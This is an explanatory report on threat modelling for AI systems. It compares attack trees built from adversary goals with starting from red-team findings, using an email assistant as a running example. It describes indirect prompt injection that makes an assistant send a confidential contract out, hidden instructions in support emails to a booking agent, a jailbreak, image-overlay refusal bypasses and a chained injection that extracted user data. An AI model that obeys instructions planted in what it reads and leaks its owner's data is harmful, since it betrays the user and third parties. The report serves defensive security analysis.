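# Threat modelling for AI systems: starting from adversary goals or from attack paths found by red teams

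## What a threat model is and where it can start

A threat model is a structured account of who or what could harm or misuse a system, how, with what effect, and what the people responsible do about it. Threat modelling is the work of producing that account. Much of its toolkit dates from the 1990s. *Advanced Threat Modeling (ATM)* (Mead, 2017), a course from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, lists software vendors, carmakers, financial firms and the US Department of Defense as users of threat modelling, which is mandatory at the Department. Teams try to do threat modelling early in a project, while the design is still easy to change.

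AI systems have brought new threats and a disagreement about where threat modelling should begin. An analyst can start with the people who might attack the system and what they want. Another option is to start with attacks that have already worked, in authorised tests or in real life, and infer the dangers from those.

### The basic terms

An assistant built on a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots, might read and summarise one person's email and send messages in that person's name. It is an agent because it takes actions through tools rather than only producing text.

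The assets are whatever the user would mind losing, such as the contents of the mailbox, accurate summaries, and the trust of correspondents. An adversary is anyone who wants to damage or exploit those assets, such as a business rival who wants to see a contract. A threat is a possible harm, here that the rival gets the contract through the assistant. A weakness is a property that makes a step of an attack possible. Here, the assistant cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from instructions that somebody else has written into an email. Attacks that exploit this weakness are called indirect prompt injection. If the rival reads the contract and undercuts the user's bid, the impact is the lost business.

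An attack path is the sequence of steps in between. The rival sends an email that contains a hidden instruction. The assistant reads the email to summarise it, follows the instruction, finds the contract in the mailbox and emails it out, without anyone having stolen a password.

Trail of Bits (2025), a security consultancy, divides the path differently. It pairs each connection between components with an actor who could use it, and writes each threat scenario about a single connection that crosses a trust boundary, the line between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. An attack path usually includes several such connections. This matters for the assistant because reading a stranger's email and sending a message are each harmless alone.

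The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US standards institute NIST, connects most of these terms. A threat source with some capability, intent and choice of target initiates a threat event, which exploits a vulnerability and causes an adverse impact. Risk combines that impact with the overall likelihood. Mead divides the vulnerability into a flaw, the attacker's access to it, and the attacker's capability to exploit it. The assistant's confusion about instructions is only the first of these three parts. The rival gets access easily, since anybody can send an email. The capability required depends on how well the developers have trained the model to ignore instructions in emails.

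The terms "red team" and "incident" refer to two sources of evidence. A red team is a group that attacks a system with permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that red teams must test whole AI systems, not only the models inside them. For the assistant, that would include the mailbox connection and the sending tool. An incident is an attack or harmful failure that happened outside any test.

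### Four questions

Most modern threat modelling fits under four questions, and Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains their exact wording. The first, "What are we working on?", calls for a sketch, which for the assistant would show a mailbox, a model, a sending tool and the arrows between them. The second is "What can go wrong?" The third is "What are we going to do about it?", and a team can fix the problem, accept the risk, transfer it to someone else or drop the feature. The fourth is "Did we do a good job?" The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* has "a good enough job" instead, a change that Shostack thinks helps beginners but draws attention away from the long run.

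Shostack left the question "What can go wrong?" open so that people without training in a particular threat modelling method could answer it too. Many methods come with a fixed form of answer, such as a list of threat categories or a sequence of attack stages. Adversary goals and discovered attack paths are two starting points for answering the question.

Shostack uses evidence from attacks at the end of his scheme, to evaluate a threat model that already exists. He suggests that a team can judge its work over time by whether penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and incident reports turn up fewer or milder issues. A team that starts from attack evidence uses the same findings much earlier, as answers to "What can go wrong?"

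### Places to begin

Mead groups approaches to threat modelling by whether they focus on adversaries and their goals, the system's assets, its design, or its implementation. In *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, a 2008 column he wrote while at Microsoft, Shostack compares attackers, assets and design as starting points and acknowledges their limits.

In his view, starting from attackers works well against a foreign army with a known doctrine, but less well against a loose group of anonymous hackers. He also doubted that people can learn to "think like an attacker" as a repeatable process, and advised anyone who tries it to use a small, standard set of written attacker descriptions. Even so, the habit is common among security people. When they ask each other "What's your threat model?", the usual answers in Shostack + Associates' *Helpful Tools* (2014) describe a person, such as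 someone with physical access to a machine.

Starting from assets means listing what an attacker would want and then working out how the attacker might get it. In an exchange on the blog Shostack + Friends (2014), one side argued that this approach works better for a bank or a healthcare company because more of the organisation can take part and the link to business impact is clear. The other side replied that consultants may like assets more than others do, and that assets are less helpful the closer one is to the code. In *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, Microsoft tells teams to start with assets rather than attacks, and counts users' safety and their trust in the system's output as assets. One result is a list of things the system should never do, which for the assistant would include forwarding a contract to a stranger.

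An analyst who starts from the design first draws a data-flow diagram. It shows external entities (the user, the stranger who writes in), processes (the model), data stores (the mailbox), the data flows that connect them, and the trust boundaries. The analyst then checks each element for threats, often using STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg invented in 1999. The name stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers that nobody granted). An analyst applying STRIDE to the assistant might find that a stranger could pose as the user's bank (spoofing), or that a flood of messages could stop the summaries (denial of service). Shostack illustrates repudiation with the sentence "I didn't send that e-mail", which the owner of such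 an assistant might say truthfully if the assistant had sent it.

The starting point affects what an analyst finds. Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018) reviewed twelve methods in *Threat Modeling* and reported that STRIDE raises fairly few false alarms but misses a fair number of real threats. Persona non Grata, in which analysts describe typical attackers' motives and skills, also raises few false alarms but tends to find only certain kinds of threat. Security Cards, a brainstorming deck about motives, resources and methods, helps analysts find almost every kind of threat but also raises many false alarms. These comparisons rest on very few studies and predate LLM assistants, so they don't show which method suits AI best.

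The remaining starting point is an attack that has already worked. Usually, though, the threat model comes before the testing. Google Cloud recommends using the attack paths in a threat model to help set the scope of penetration tests and red-team exercises. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* presents starting early from the architecture as an alternative to responding to "random" issues from penetration testing. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a method for decentralised organisations, defines threat modelling as reasoning about failure "before failure is demonstrated empirically". Taken literally, that definition rules out starting from red-team results.

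The definition looks too narrow. If a red team shows that one email can make the assistant give up a contract, somebody still has to work out which other inputs and tools share the weakness, which means reasoning about failures nobody has yet seen. Teachers and practitioners already allow for this kind of work to some extent. Portland State University's course page *Threat Modeling* includes retrospective modelling after an incident among the occasions for the work. PASTA, a seven-stage method from 2012 that Shevchenko and colleagues describe, brings in threat intelligence at its fourth stage and existing vulnerability reports at its fifth, though by then the analysts have fixed their objectives and drawn their diagrams.

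### Outside-in and inside-out

Outside-in threat modelling starts from assumed adversaries and their goals and works back to how they could achieve those goals. For example, the analyst might suppose a rival wants the contract and look for every route to it, often using an attack tree, a diagram with the goal at its root. Inside-out threat modelling starts from attack paths that worked in red-team exercises or incidents and works forward to the threats they imply. If a tester shows that a hidden instruction can make the assistant send a message, the analyst asks who would want that, what else the assistant might send, and how bad it would be.

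Assets and system design are useful in both directions. Tracing a path either way requires some picture of the system, and even a list of assets implies an adversary, since Shostack defines digital assets as things "an attacker wants to read, tamper with, or deny you the use of".

Published sources use "outside-in" and "inside-out" differently. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* (Vu, 2025) uses them for two checks on a single scenario. Outside-in context establishes whether an adversary's behaviour is relevant at all, and inside-out context establishes whether it applies to one's own system. The scenarios worth testing are those that pass both checks. Dark Reading's trade-press article *4 Reasons to Take an 'Inside Out' View of Security* uses "outside in" to mean trying to keep intruders out and "inside out" to mean protecting the most valuable data first. Vu's usage is closer to the one in this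 report because it also distinguishes knowledge of adversaries from knowledge of the system. But Vu's inside-out context can come from an architecture review, without a demonstrated attack.

### Attacks on a system and misuse of it

The rival's email is an attack on an AI system. The user is the victim, and the assistant does something its owner would never have asked for. In misuse, the user is the adversary. For example, an account holder might use the assistant to write persuasive fraud letters and send them to hundreds of pensioners. The assistant does exactly what its user wants, and the harm falls on third parties.

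Most of the basic terms change meaning between the two cases. In the fraud case, the assets are the pensioners' savings, which do not appear on a diagram of the system. The adversary does not need to break in, having bought access from the provider. The weakness is that the assistant complies, or that nobody notices the volume of mail. A STRIDE analysis of the mailbox and its connections would find little wrong, because the user has stayed within their permissions. Microsoft offers three questions that fit both cases: who the adversary is, what they are trying to achieve, and how the system could help them, intentionally or not. An attack can also combine the two, as when an outsider takes over the assistant through an email and uses it to defraud the user's contacts.

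Microsoft's guidance also covers "accidental misuse", such as a user relying on a wrong summary. These failures can do real damage, but an analysis that starts from adversary goals does not cover them because they involve no adversary.

### Why AI systems strain the older methods

Threat modelling developed around software that does the same thing every time it receives the same input, which an LLM may not do. The assistant could ignore a hidden instruction on nineteen mornings and obey it on the twentieth, so one failed attack is weak evidence of safety. The analyst has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare extremes, which matter because of scale. Microsoft points out that something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide.

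A second difficulty is that data and instructions reach the model in one stream. An ordinary mail program stores and displays the text of an email. The assistant's model receives that text together with its owner's requests, and its developers have trained it to be helpful and to do as the text asks. A data-flow diagram shows this as a single arrow from mailbox to model, without indicating that it may carry commands. *TRACE* describes the assumption that a system behaves correctly if every permission check passes. That assumption fails in the theft of the contract, where every check passes because the assistant has permission to read the mailbox and to send mail. STRIDE's "information disclosure" category describes the outcome well enough, but the method gives the analyst no particular reason to suspect that arrow.

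Because the assistant has tools, a hidden instruction can cause it to send a message, whereas a chatbot without tools would only produce a bad paragraph. If the assistant also keeps a memory, the instruction may take effect long after the email arrived. Microsoft reports that many teams see AI systems fail more in the gaps between components than at their obvious boundaries. It advises treating the step that combines instructions, memory and retrieved text into the model's input as a security boundary.

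Microsoft overstates the contrast with older practice when it describes traditional threat modelling as assuming that engineers can remove risks completely. Mead was teaching in 2017 that perfect security does not exist. In Mead's account, which suits LLMs rather well, a system is secure only against a given attacker with given resources, with some probability and under stated conditions.

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested some newer methods directly in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. They searched the literature and narrowed 337 candidate papers to eight, only four of which dealt with generative AI. They applied three of the methods to a small company's working system, which is similar to the email assistant. It reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. Its diagram had 10 processes (3 of them LLM-assisted),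 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. One method listed STRIDE threats by group of assets. Another began from attacks on datasets, models and inputs. The third, ThreatFinderAI, added AI-specific assets to the diagram and drew on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

The methods found different threats, and they gave little help with the software supply chain (an LLM bought from another firm, for instance) or with human-centred problems. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues call STRIDE insufficient for generative AI, but they base this on earlier literature and did not run plain STRIDE on the system. They scored each method by its coverage of the relevant entries in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list that security practitioners compiled. This score measures how well a method recovers threats that practitioners already know about, so a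 method gets no credit for finding a threat that isn't on the list.

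## Starting from the adversary's goals

A major argument for outside-in threat modelling is that it can identify threats that are not yet on any list. An analyst can ask how a rival would steal a contract through the email assistant before anyone has done it, and even before the assistant exists.

### Why begin with goals

An analysis that starts from the adversary's goals can begin very early in a project, before there is a system for a red team to attack. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) contrasts attack trees with attack graphs, which use a network's known vulnerabilities and access rules to map an intruder's possible moves through it. Those details often become available only late in development or after release, but an attack tree needs only a goal and a rough sketch of the system. A team that draws one for the email assistant in the first week can still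 decide that the assistant will never send a message without the user's approval.

Goals also help a team choose what to test, since an LLM accepts far more inputs than testers have time to try. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) cites earlier research at the Software Engineering Institute that criticised the red teaming of generative AI for lacking a connection to real-world harm. An analyst who starts from the theft of a contract already has that connection.

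*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives an early example using PGP, a program for encrypting email. People argued about how long its encryption keys should be. Schneier's tree started from the goal of reading an encrypted message and included far easier routes than breaking the encryption, such as recording what the victim types. He compared a longer key to a single huge stake, which helps only if the enemy charges straight at it. A team could repeat the mistake with the email assistant by spending its whole budget on defences against hidden instructions while users protect their mailboxes with weak passwords.

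The remaining argument for starting from goals is that they change more slowly than techniques. Businesses wanted to read their rivals' letters long before anyone built an LLM. An attack tree that starts from such a goal can include attacks that nobody has tried, provided the analyst thinks of them. This matters most for severe harms, because analysts shouldn't wait for the first incident to learn about them.

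### Listing the actors

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* sorts adversaries into individuals, groups, organisations and nation-states. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adapts that list for AI agents and applies it to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The hypothetical user is a developer who runs an online booking business alone. The agent can run commands, browse the web, query the customer database and answer support emails.

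They keep an actor only if it has a credible motive and a workable way in. This leaves three adversaries: a malicious customer with little technical skill, a competitor with moderate skill, and an opportunistic outsider who plants instructions on web pages. They exclude nation-states but keep accidents as a source of harm without an adversary. The filter keeps the work manageable, but wrongly excluding an actor is a serious mistake because they then build no tree for it.

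A similar list for the email assistant might include the business rival, an opportunist who sends the same hidden instruction to thousands of mailboxes, the supplier of a malicious plug-in, and the account holder who wants the assistant to write fraud letters.

### Describing each actor

The next step is to write down what each actor wants and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which offers four dimensions for this.

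An attacker may want to stop the system from working (an availability breakdown), make it produce what the attacker wants (an integrity violation), or obtain restricted information (a privacy compromise). For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

Capabilities describe what the attacker controls. With training data control, the attacker can insert or change examples the model learns from. With query access, the attacker can send the model requests. Resource control lets the attacker change documents, web pages or other material that the model will read while running. Model control lets the attacker alter the model's parameters, for instance because the developer has published them.

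The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the system, to black-box, where they know almost nothing. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. The last dimension is whether the attack happens during training or deployment.

The rival seeks a privacy compromise at the deployment stage and has resource control and black-box knowledge. It does not need query access, because the hidden instruction arrives by email. An analyst who assumed that only users can attack the assistant would miss the rival.

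The taxonomy leaves out the attacker's money and time, which resource control does not cover despite its name. Schneier includes money and tolerance of risk. A criminal gang may accept expensive attacks and the prospect of prison, whereas bored graduate students will probably not bribe anyone. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds the attacker's position (outsider, legitimate user or supplier) and persistence, meaning whether the attacker tries once or keeps returning. Persistence matters when an assistant follows a hidden instruction only some of the time, because repeated attempts are more likely to succeed.

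| Actor | Goal | Control | Knowledge | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business rival | Privacy: read the contract | Emails that the assistant reads | Black-box | Some money, months of patience, fear of prosecution |
| Opportunist | Privacy: collect anything saleable | The same email in thousands of mailboxes | Black-box | Little money, no interest in this particular user |
| Plug-in supplier | Privacy: copy the mail | Code that runs beside the assistant | Knows how the assistant connects to its tools | Programming skill, a plausible product |
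| Fraudster with an account | Misuse: write letters to pensioners | Requests to the assistant | Black-box | A subscription, spare accounts |

Filling in such a table reveals two gaps. First, Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave ordinary intrusions, such as password theft, to other catalogues. An analyst who used only their taxonomy would miss the possibility that the rival logs in with a stolen password. Second, misuse enablement requires the attacker to get round a restriction. If the assistant writes the fraud letters on request, the pensioners lose their savings, but this is not an attack under the taxonomy.

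*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, makes a different criticism, that NIST sorts attacks by goal and so lists the same attack in several places. Model poisoning (tampering with the model itself), for example, has three separate identifiers. The guide sorts by technique instead, which makes it easier to look up an attack. The repetition is less of a problem for analysts who start from the adversary's goals, because one technique can serve several goals and they need to find it under each.

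### Building the tree

Schneier uses a safe to explain attack trees. The root is the goal, opening the safe. The nodes below it are alternative ways to do this, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination. These form an OR node, because any one of them is enough. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node, because the thief has to overhear a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

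Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, a chapter of his book on threat modelling, recommends putting an attacker's goal or a high-impact action at the root of an attack tree. For the first level of branches, he suggests starting points such as gaining physical access, subverting software and subverting a person. Hidden instructions do not fit neatly under any of these, because the software runs as its developers built it and the attacker deceives no human being. An analyst of an AI system therefore needs another branch for getting the model to act against its owner.

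Van hamme and colleagues use a tree with four levels. The root is a specific harm, such as the theft of customer records. The levels below it are the objectives the attacker must achieve, the general techniques for each objective, and the concrete points in the system where a technique could work. They find that an attacker who wants to steal data from an agent must achieve two objectives, redirecting the model and getting the data out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, classes some attacker goals, such as gaining extra privileges or a lasting foothold, as enablers of others. These goals usually belong in the middle of a tree, with the harm they lead to at the root.

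For the email assistant, a small tree with the root "read confidential mail" has three alternative branches:

- The rival logs in as the user with a stolen password.
- The rival uses a hidden instruction. The assistant must read the email, the model must follow the instruction, and the assistant must send the mail out.
- The user installs a malicious plug-in, which copies the mail over its own connection.

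Shostack suggests going through the finished tree to find further ways of reaching each node, then marking the branches that existing defences prevent. He prefers marking them to deleting them, because later readers can see that somebody considered the attack and testers can check whether it really is impossible.

### Scoring the branches

The simplest score is "possible" or "impossible". With costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, and an AND node takes the sum, since the attacker has to pay for every step. Probabilities follow different rules. If an attacker needs every step to succeed, the chances multiply:

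P(all steps succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If any one of several independent routes is enough, the attacker fails only when all of them fail:

P(at least one route succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The following numbers for the email assistant are invented. Suppose the rival tries each route once. A stolen login works with probability 0.05 and the malicious plug-in with probability 0.02. For the hidden instruction, the assistant reads the email with probability 0.9, the model follows the instruction with probability 0.2, and the data gets out with probability 0.5, so this route works with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09. The probability that at least one route works is 1 − (0.95 × 0.91 × 0.98), or about 0.153.

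Now suppose the team removes the assistant's ability to send data out. The hidden-instruction branch falls to zero, and the total falls to 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or about 0.069. Training the model to obey half as many hidden instructions would only reduce the total to about 0.111, and protecting the login perfectly would only reduce it to about 0.108.

Even invented numbers can be useful for a comparison like this. Removing the power to send beats perfect login protection if the model obeys more than about one in nine hidden instructions. To choose between the two, the team only needs to know whether the rate is above or below one in nine, which a red team could often find out with a modest test.

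### What independence hides

Both formulas treat the events as independent. For steps in a sequence, the analyst can avoid this assumption by estimating each step's chance given that the earlier ones have succeeded, which makes multiplication exact. If the three figures come from separate tests, the product can be badly wrong. For example, an email short enough to slip past a filter may be too short to persuade the model. Individual chances of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 are compatible with a joint chance anywhere between 0 and 0.2.

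Dependence between alternatives causes less error here. The total must lie between 0.09, the chance that the best single route works, and 0.16, the sum of all three chances. It falls towards 0.09 if the routes tend to work on the same people, perhaps because a careless user both reuses passwords and installs strange plug-ins.

Branches may also share a step. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) gives the example of a pickpocket who can succeed through skill or luck but has to walk beside the victim either way. A calculation that treats the two branches as separate counts the walk twice. The same problem arises with the email assistant if the rival steals passwords through deceptive emails, since one good spam filter would then block two branches.

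Repeated attempts are harder to account for. If each hidden instruction were an independent trial, a rival who sent ten emails would succeed by that route with probability 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 0.61. But the 0.5 for getting data out may reflect the analyst's uncertainty about how the company has set up the assistant. In that case, a way out is either open for all ten emails or closed for all ten, so the probability of success is about 0.43, and no number of emails can raise it above 0.5.

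The risk also depends on how the attacker chooses among routes. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes two models by Yager, one in which the attacker tries every available action and one in which the attacker picks the most promising. The second formula above suits an attacker who tries everything. For a rival who picks one route, the risk starts at 0.09 and falls to 0.05 after the fix. In practice, a rival who finds the route through the assistant closed may put more effort into stealing the password, which would raise the 0.05. A tree with fixed numbers therefore tends to overstate how much a defence helps.

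### Scoring without probabilities

Many analysts avoid precise probabilities and use levels such as low, moderate and high. *strideSEA* (2025), which combines attack trees with STRIDE, converts these levels to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. This makes the arithmetic easy, but the result depends on how finely the analyst divides an attack. One moderate step scores 0.5. If the analyst splits it into two moderate steps, the score drops to 0.25, although the system has not changed.

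Rather than multiplying likelihoods, Van hamme and colleagues take the highest among alternatives, because an attacker will prefer the easiest route, and the lowest among objectives that must all succeed. They then combine the result with the impact on a scale that runs up to 9. In their main example, a malicious customer tries to obtain other customers' records by emailing the booking business's agent a support request with hidden instructions. With the default settings, this risk scores 9.

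Cutting off the agent's command-line tools from the network left the score at 9, because the agent could still email the records out or place them in a link that the developer's chat program would open automatically. The score fell to 3 only after Van hamme and colleagues added a list of permitted email recipients and a filter for links. Throughout, they rated the hidden instruction itself as highly likely to work, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails. All of these scores are expert judgements, and Van hamme and colleagues suggest using red-team results to calibrate them.

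Under the scoring rule, closing only one of several equally easy routes doesn't improve the score, which sensibly discourages half-measures. But the score can also understate risk. If an attacker tries ten independent routes, each with a 0.05 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 0.40, but the score is 0.05. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this problem and partly address it by also considering all the feasible routes together.

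### Deriving tests and defences

A branch of the tree can become a test specification. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) proposes "threat snapshots", which record the agent under attack, its state at that moment, the attacker's objective, how the attack reaches the agent and the criterion for success. In one example, a coding assistant reads a file of project rules that an attacker has tampered with so that the assistant will add a particular malicious package to its code.

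For the email assistant, a snapshot might specify a mailbox containing a dummy contract and an incoming email from a stranger. The attack would succeed if any of the contract's text reached an outside address. The team would run many variants and replace the invented 0.2 and 0.5 with the rates it observed.

The tree also shows where a defence would help most. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew trees for attacks on a healthcare assistant, where the attacker's goal was to interfere with medical procedures, leak patient records or disrupt access. Attack paths using ordinary intrusions, attacks on the model and manipulated prompts tended to pass through the same few points, where one control could block several paths.

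Each step was scored with the part of CVSS, a standard system for rating software vulnerabilities, that considers how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to act. A defence changes the score if it changes one of these factors. Requiring human review, for instance, adds an action that the attacker cannot perform alone. Monitoring leaves the score unchanged because it limits the damage without making the attack harder.

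One of Nagaraja and Bahsi's rules seems to overstate how hard an attack is. They rate a later step as complex if at least half of the possible footholds before it are complex. Suppose an attacker can start from either of two easy footholds and the team hardens one. The next step is now rated complex, even though the attacker can still use the other foothold. This treatment of ties is optimistic for estimating risk, although Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative.

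### Starting from assets or losses

One related approach, the asset-first advice that Microsoft published in February 2026, also begins with an outcome but puts less weight on the person who wants it. The advice includes setting "never do" boundaries. Its list of assets includes the integrity of the instructions and context reaching the model and of the agent's actions. Microsoft warns that teams often underprotect abstract assets like correctness.

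A "never do" boundary names an outcome to prevent, as the root of an attack tree does, but it doesn't specify an attacker. "Never send confidential mail to an unapproved address" applies whether the cause is a rival, an opportunist or a mistake by the model. Testers can check it without knowing anyone's motives. The boundary also suggests limits on the assistant, such as allowing only approved destinations or requiring human consent for irreversible actions. If a team cannot defend a feature without unacceptable harm to the people it affects, Microsoft advises rethinking the feature.

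The OpenClaw study shows why it can help to leave the attacker out of the analysis. In one scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent drops the word "unpaid" and cancels the paid ones too. Van hamme and colleagues score this risk at 6, and at 3 if the agent can only read the database. The 6 is probably too high, because their method uses the highest impact rating for any source of harm, including adversaries. They had rated the impact of accidental corruption as moderate, which gives a score of 4 on their scale.

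Another related method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), comes from safety engineering. It starts from losses, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) defines as the real-world outcomes that people want to prevent. The analyst next identifies hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss, and draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part and what feedback comes back. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions and the scenarios that could cause them. An AI system can create a hazard even when it behaves exactly as its developers trained it to.

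STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, adds deliberate attacks to the scenarios. For the email assistant, the loss might be a lost contract, the hazard might be confidential text in a message to an outsider, and the unsafe control action might be a "send" command without approval. Either a hidden instruction or a muddled address book could cause that command. Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one repair may prevent both.

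The method was tested in a wargame about a swarm of surveillance drones that one person supervises with the help of AI. A blue team used STPA-Sec to choose defences. A red team, which did not know the design, used a modified form to plan attacks. Both teams identified the same four losses, but blue ranked loss of life first and red ranked loss of sensitive information first.

The red team produced 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the attacks. Three attacks succeeded and seven partly succeeded. One successful attack exploited the drones' tendency to investigate anything ambiguous, luring them away from the real threat. An attempt to disguise attackers as friendly troops failed because the blue team had given its own forces identifying tags.

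Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. Blue foresaw 10 of the 21 attacks, but no team used a different method, so the exercise cannot show whether STPA-Sec was the reason. A wargame also cannot establish what would happen in the field. Walsh and colleagues said that only practical red teaming could determine the outcome of one attack, which used printed patterns to hide people from the drones' cameras.

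### The reproducibility objection

Blue's 11 misses somewhat support Shostack's doubt that "think like an attacker" is a process people can learn and repeat. If two competent teams draw different trees for the same system, each tree partly reflects the people who drew it. Readers may also mistake a gap in the tree for safety when the analyst failed to think of something.

In his later book chapter, Shostack calls attack trees very hard to create despite their surface appeal. He gives the example of asking how to open a safe without the combination, which may or may not lead an analyst to think of pouring liquid nitrogen on the safe and hitting it with a hammer. Nobody can know how many branches a node ought to have. He also describes a team that built trees of threats to elections. The team collected a very large set of problems but could not sort them into a tree in a guided group session,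 so individuals had to do it. Shevchenko and colleagues add that the attack-tree method assumes a high level of expertise and offers no guidelines for assessing sub-goals, attacks or risks.

Defenders of the outside-in approach can reply that analysts have to imagine less when they use standard actor profiles and threat intelligence, meaning information about what real attackers do. Some evidence supports the profiles. Shevchenko and colleagues report that Persona non Grata gives highly consistent results, but it finds a narrow range of threats, so it seems to trade breadth for consistency. Profiles can also be consistently wrong if they do not resemble real attackers.

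In 2018 the Software Engineering Institute combined Persona non Grata with the Security Cards brainstorming deck, aiming, among other things, to overlook no threats and to produce the same result whoever did the work. Shevchenko and colleagues mention only one scenario to which the combined method had been applied, which is too few to show that it achieved either aim.

Threat intelligence can be used to limit what goes into the tree, as well as which actors are listed. Shostack praises a tree of workplace fraud from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners because it draws on experience of finding and exposing fraud. For AI agents, Van hamme and colleagues choose techniques from public catalogues, including MITRE ATLAS, and match them to a diagram of the system. Two analysts with the same catalogues and diagram have less room to disagree, although Van hamme and colleagues do not report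 testing this.

An analyst who includes only attacks from catalogues becomes more consistent but cannot include an attack that nobody has tried. Shostack's procedure is a reasonable compromise, in which the analyst brainstorms the branches first and then uses lists of attackers and known attacks to check what is missing.

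## Starting from red-team findings

An attack tree is partly guesswork until someone tests its branches. In the small tree for the email assistant, the 0.2 chance that the model would follow a hidden instruction was invented. A tester who gets the assistant to send a dummy contract to an outside address has shown that this attack is possible.

### What a working attack proves

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, at least in the version tested, but no number of failed attacks can rule one out. The best argument for inside-out threat modelling is that every threat in the model traces back to a successful attack. Published lists of threats don't offer that assurance, because *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) points out that people can document a threat without anyone having demonstrated it on an agent. The survey kept 22 studies that ran a concrete attack on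 an agent, described it adequately and released material such as code or attack data. More demonstrations probably exist, since the survey left out studies that released nothing.

Testing also turns up facts that an analyst would have little reason to guess. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team tested a model that accepts text and images. The model usually refused written requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when the testers laid the malicious instructions over an image. A data-flow diagram would show two arrows into the model, but not that one is much more dangerous. A more reassuring surprise came when the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Refusals carried over well to the other languages, even though the later stage of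 training had used only English.

A second argument for starting from red-team findings is that a tester with access to the whole assistant may find a harmful combination of steps, whether or not anyone had mapped it beforehand. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), red teaming an agent has to cover whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to harm. It lists attacks that build up over several turns, arrive through a tool's output, persist in the agent's memory or pass from one agent to another.

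### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024 the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products, some of them models on their own and others complete applications. It describes what it finds in a standard format:

- **System:** the model or application under test.
- **Actor:** the person whom the testers imitate.
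- **Tactics, techniques and procedures:** the stages of the attack, the general methods, and the exact steps needed to reproduce it.
- **Weakness:** whatever made the attack possible.
- **Impact:** the harm that could follow.

Where possible, the team labels tactics and techniques with terms from MITRE ATLAS and MITRE ATT&CK, the older catalogue of techniques for attacking computer networks. Product teams, not the red team, develop the fixes.

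The actor need not be hostile, so the format covers accidental harm as well as misuse. In one case the testers posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In another they played an average user who asks an image generator for "a secretary" or "a boss", and they sent each prompt 50 times to see which genders it would depict. In a misuse case, the actor was a scammer, and the testers connected an LLM to speech software to build a system that could hold fraudulent conversations by itself. They used a jailbreak, a prompt that leads a model to disregard its safety training, to get the LLM to cooperate.

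Two of the team's operations show how different the findings can be. In one, the testers found that an application using generative AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. By uploading a specially made file, an attacker could make the server send requests to internal resources and possibly gain extra privileges. The weakness did not involve the AI model, so someone testing only the model would have missed it, as would an analyst whose diagram showed "video processing" without the software version.

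The other operation joined several weaknesses in a chain. The testers first used prompts in languages that are scarce in training data to learn which internal functions the application had. They then used indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. When they ran the script, it extracted private user data. An inventory of separate flaws might have rated the exposed function names as a minor leak, but the testers used them to work out what the script should contain.

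The format has no field for the number of attempts, so an attack that worked every time and one that worked once in a thousand tries produce the same record. The weakness field is only as useful as the diagnosis entered in it. For the video application, Bullwinkel and colleagues could enter a specific, well-known type of software flaw, but in three of their five case studies the entry is some form of inadequate safety training, which gives the product team very little help in deciding what to repair.

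### The goal inside the test

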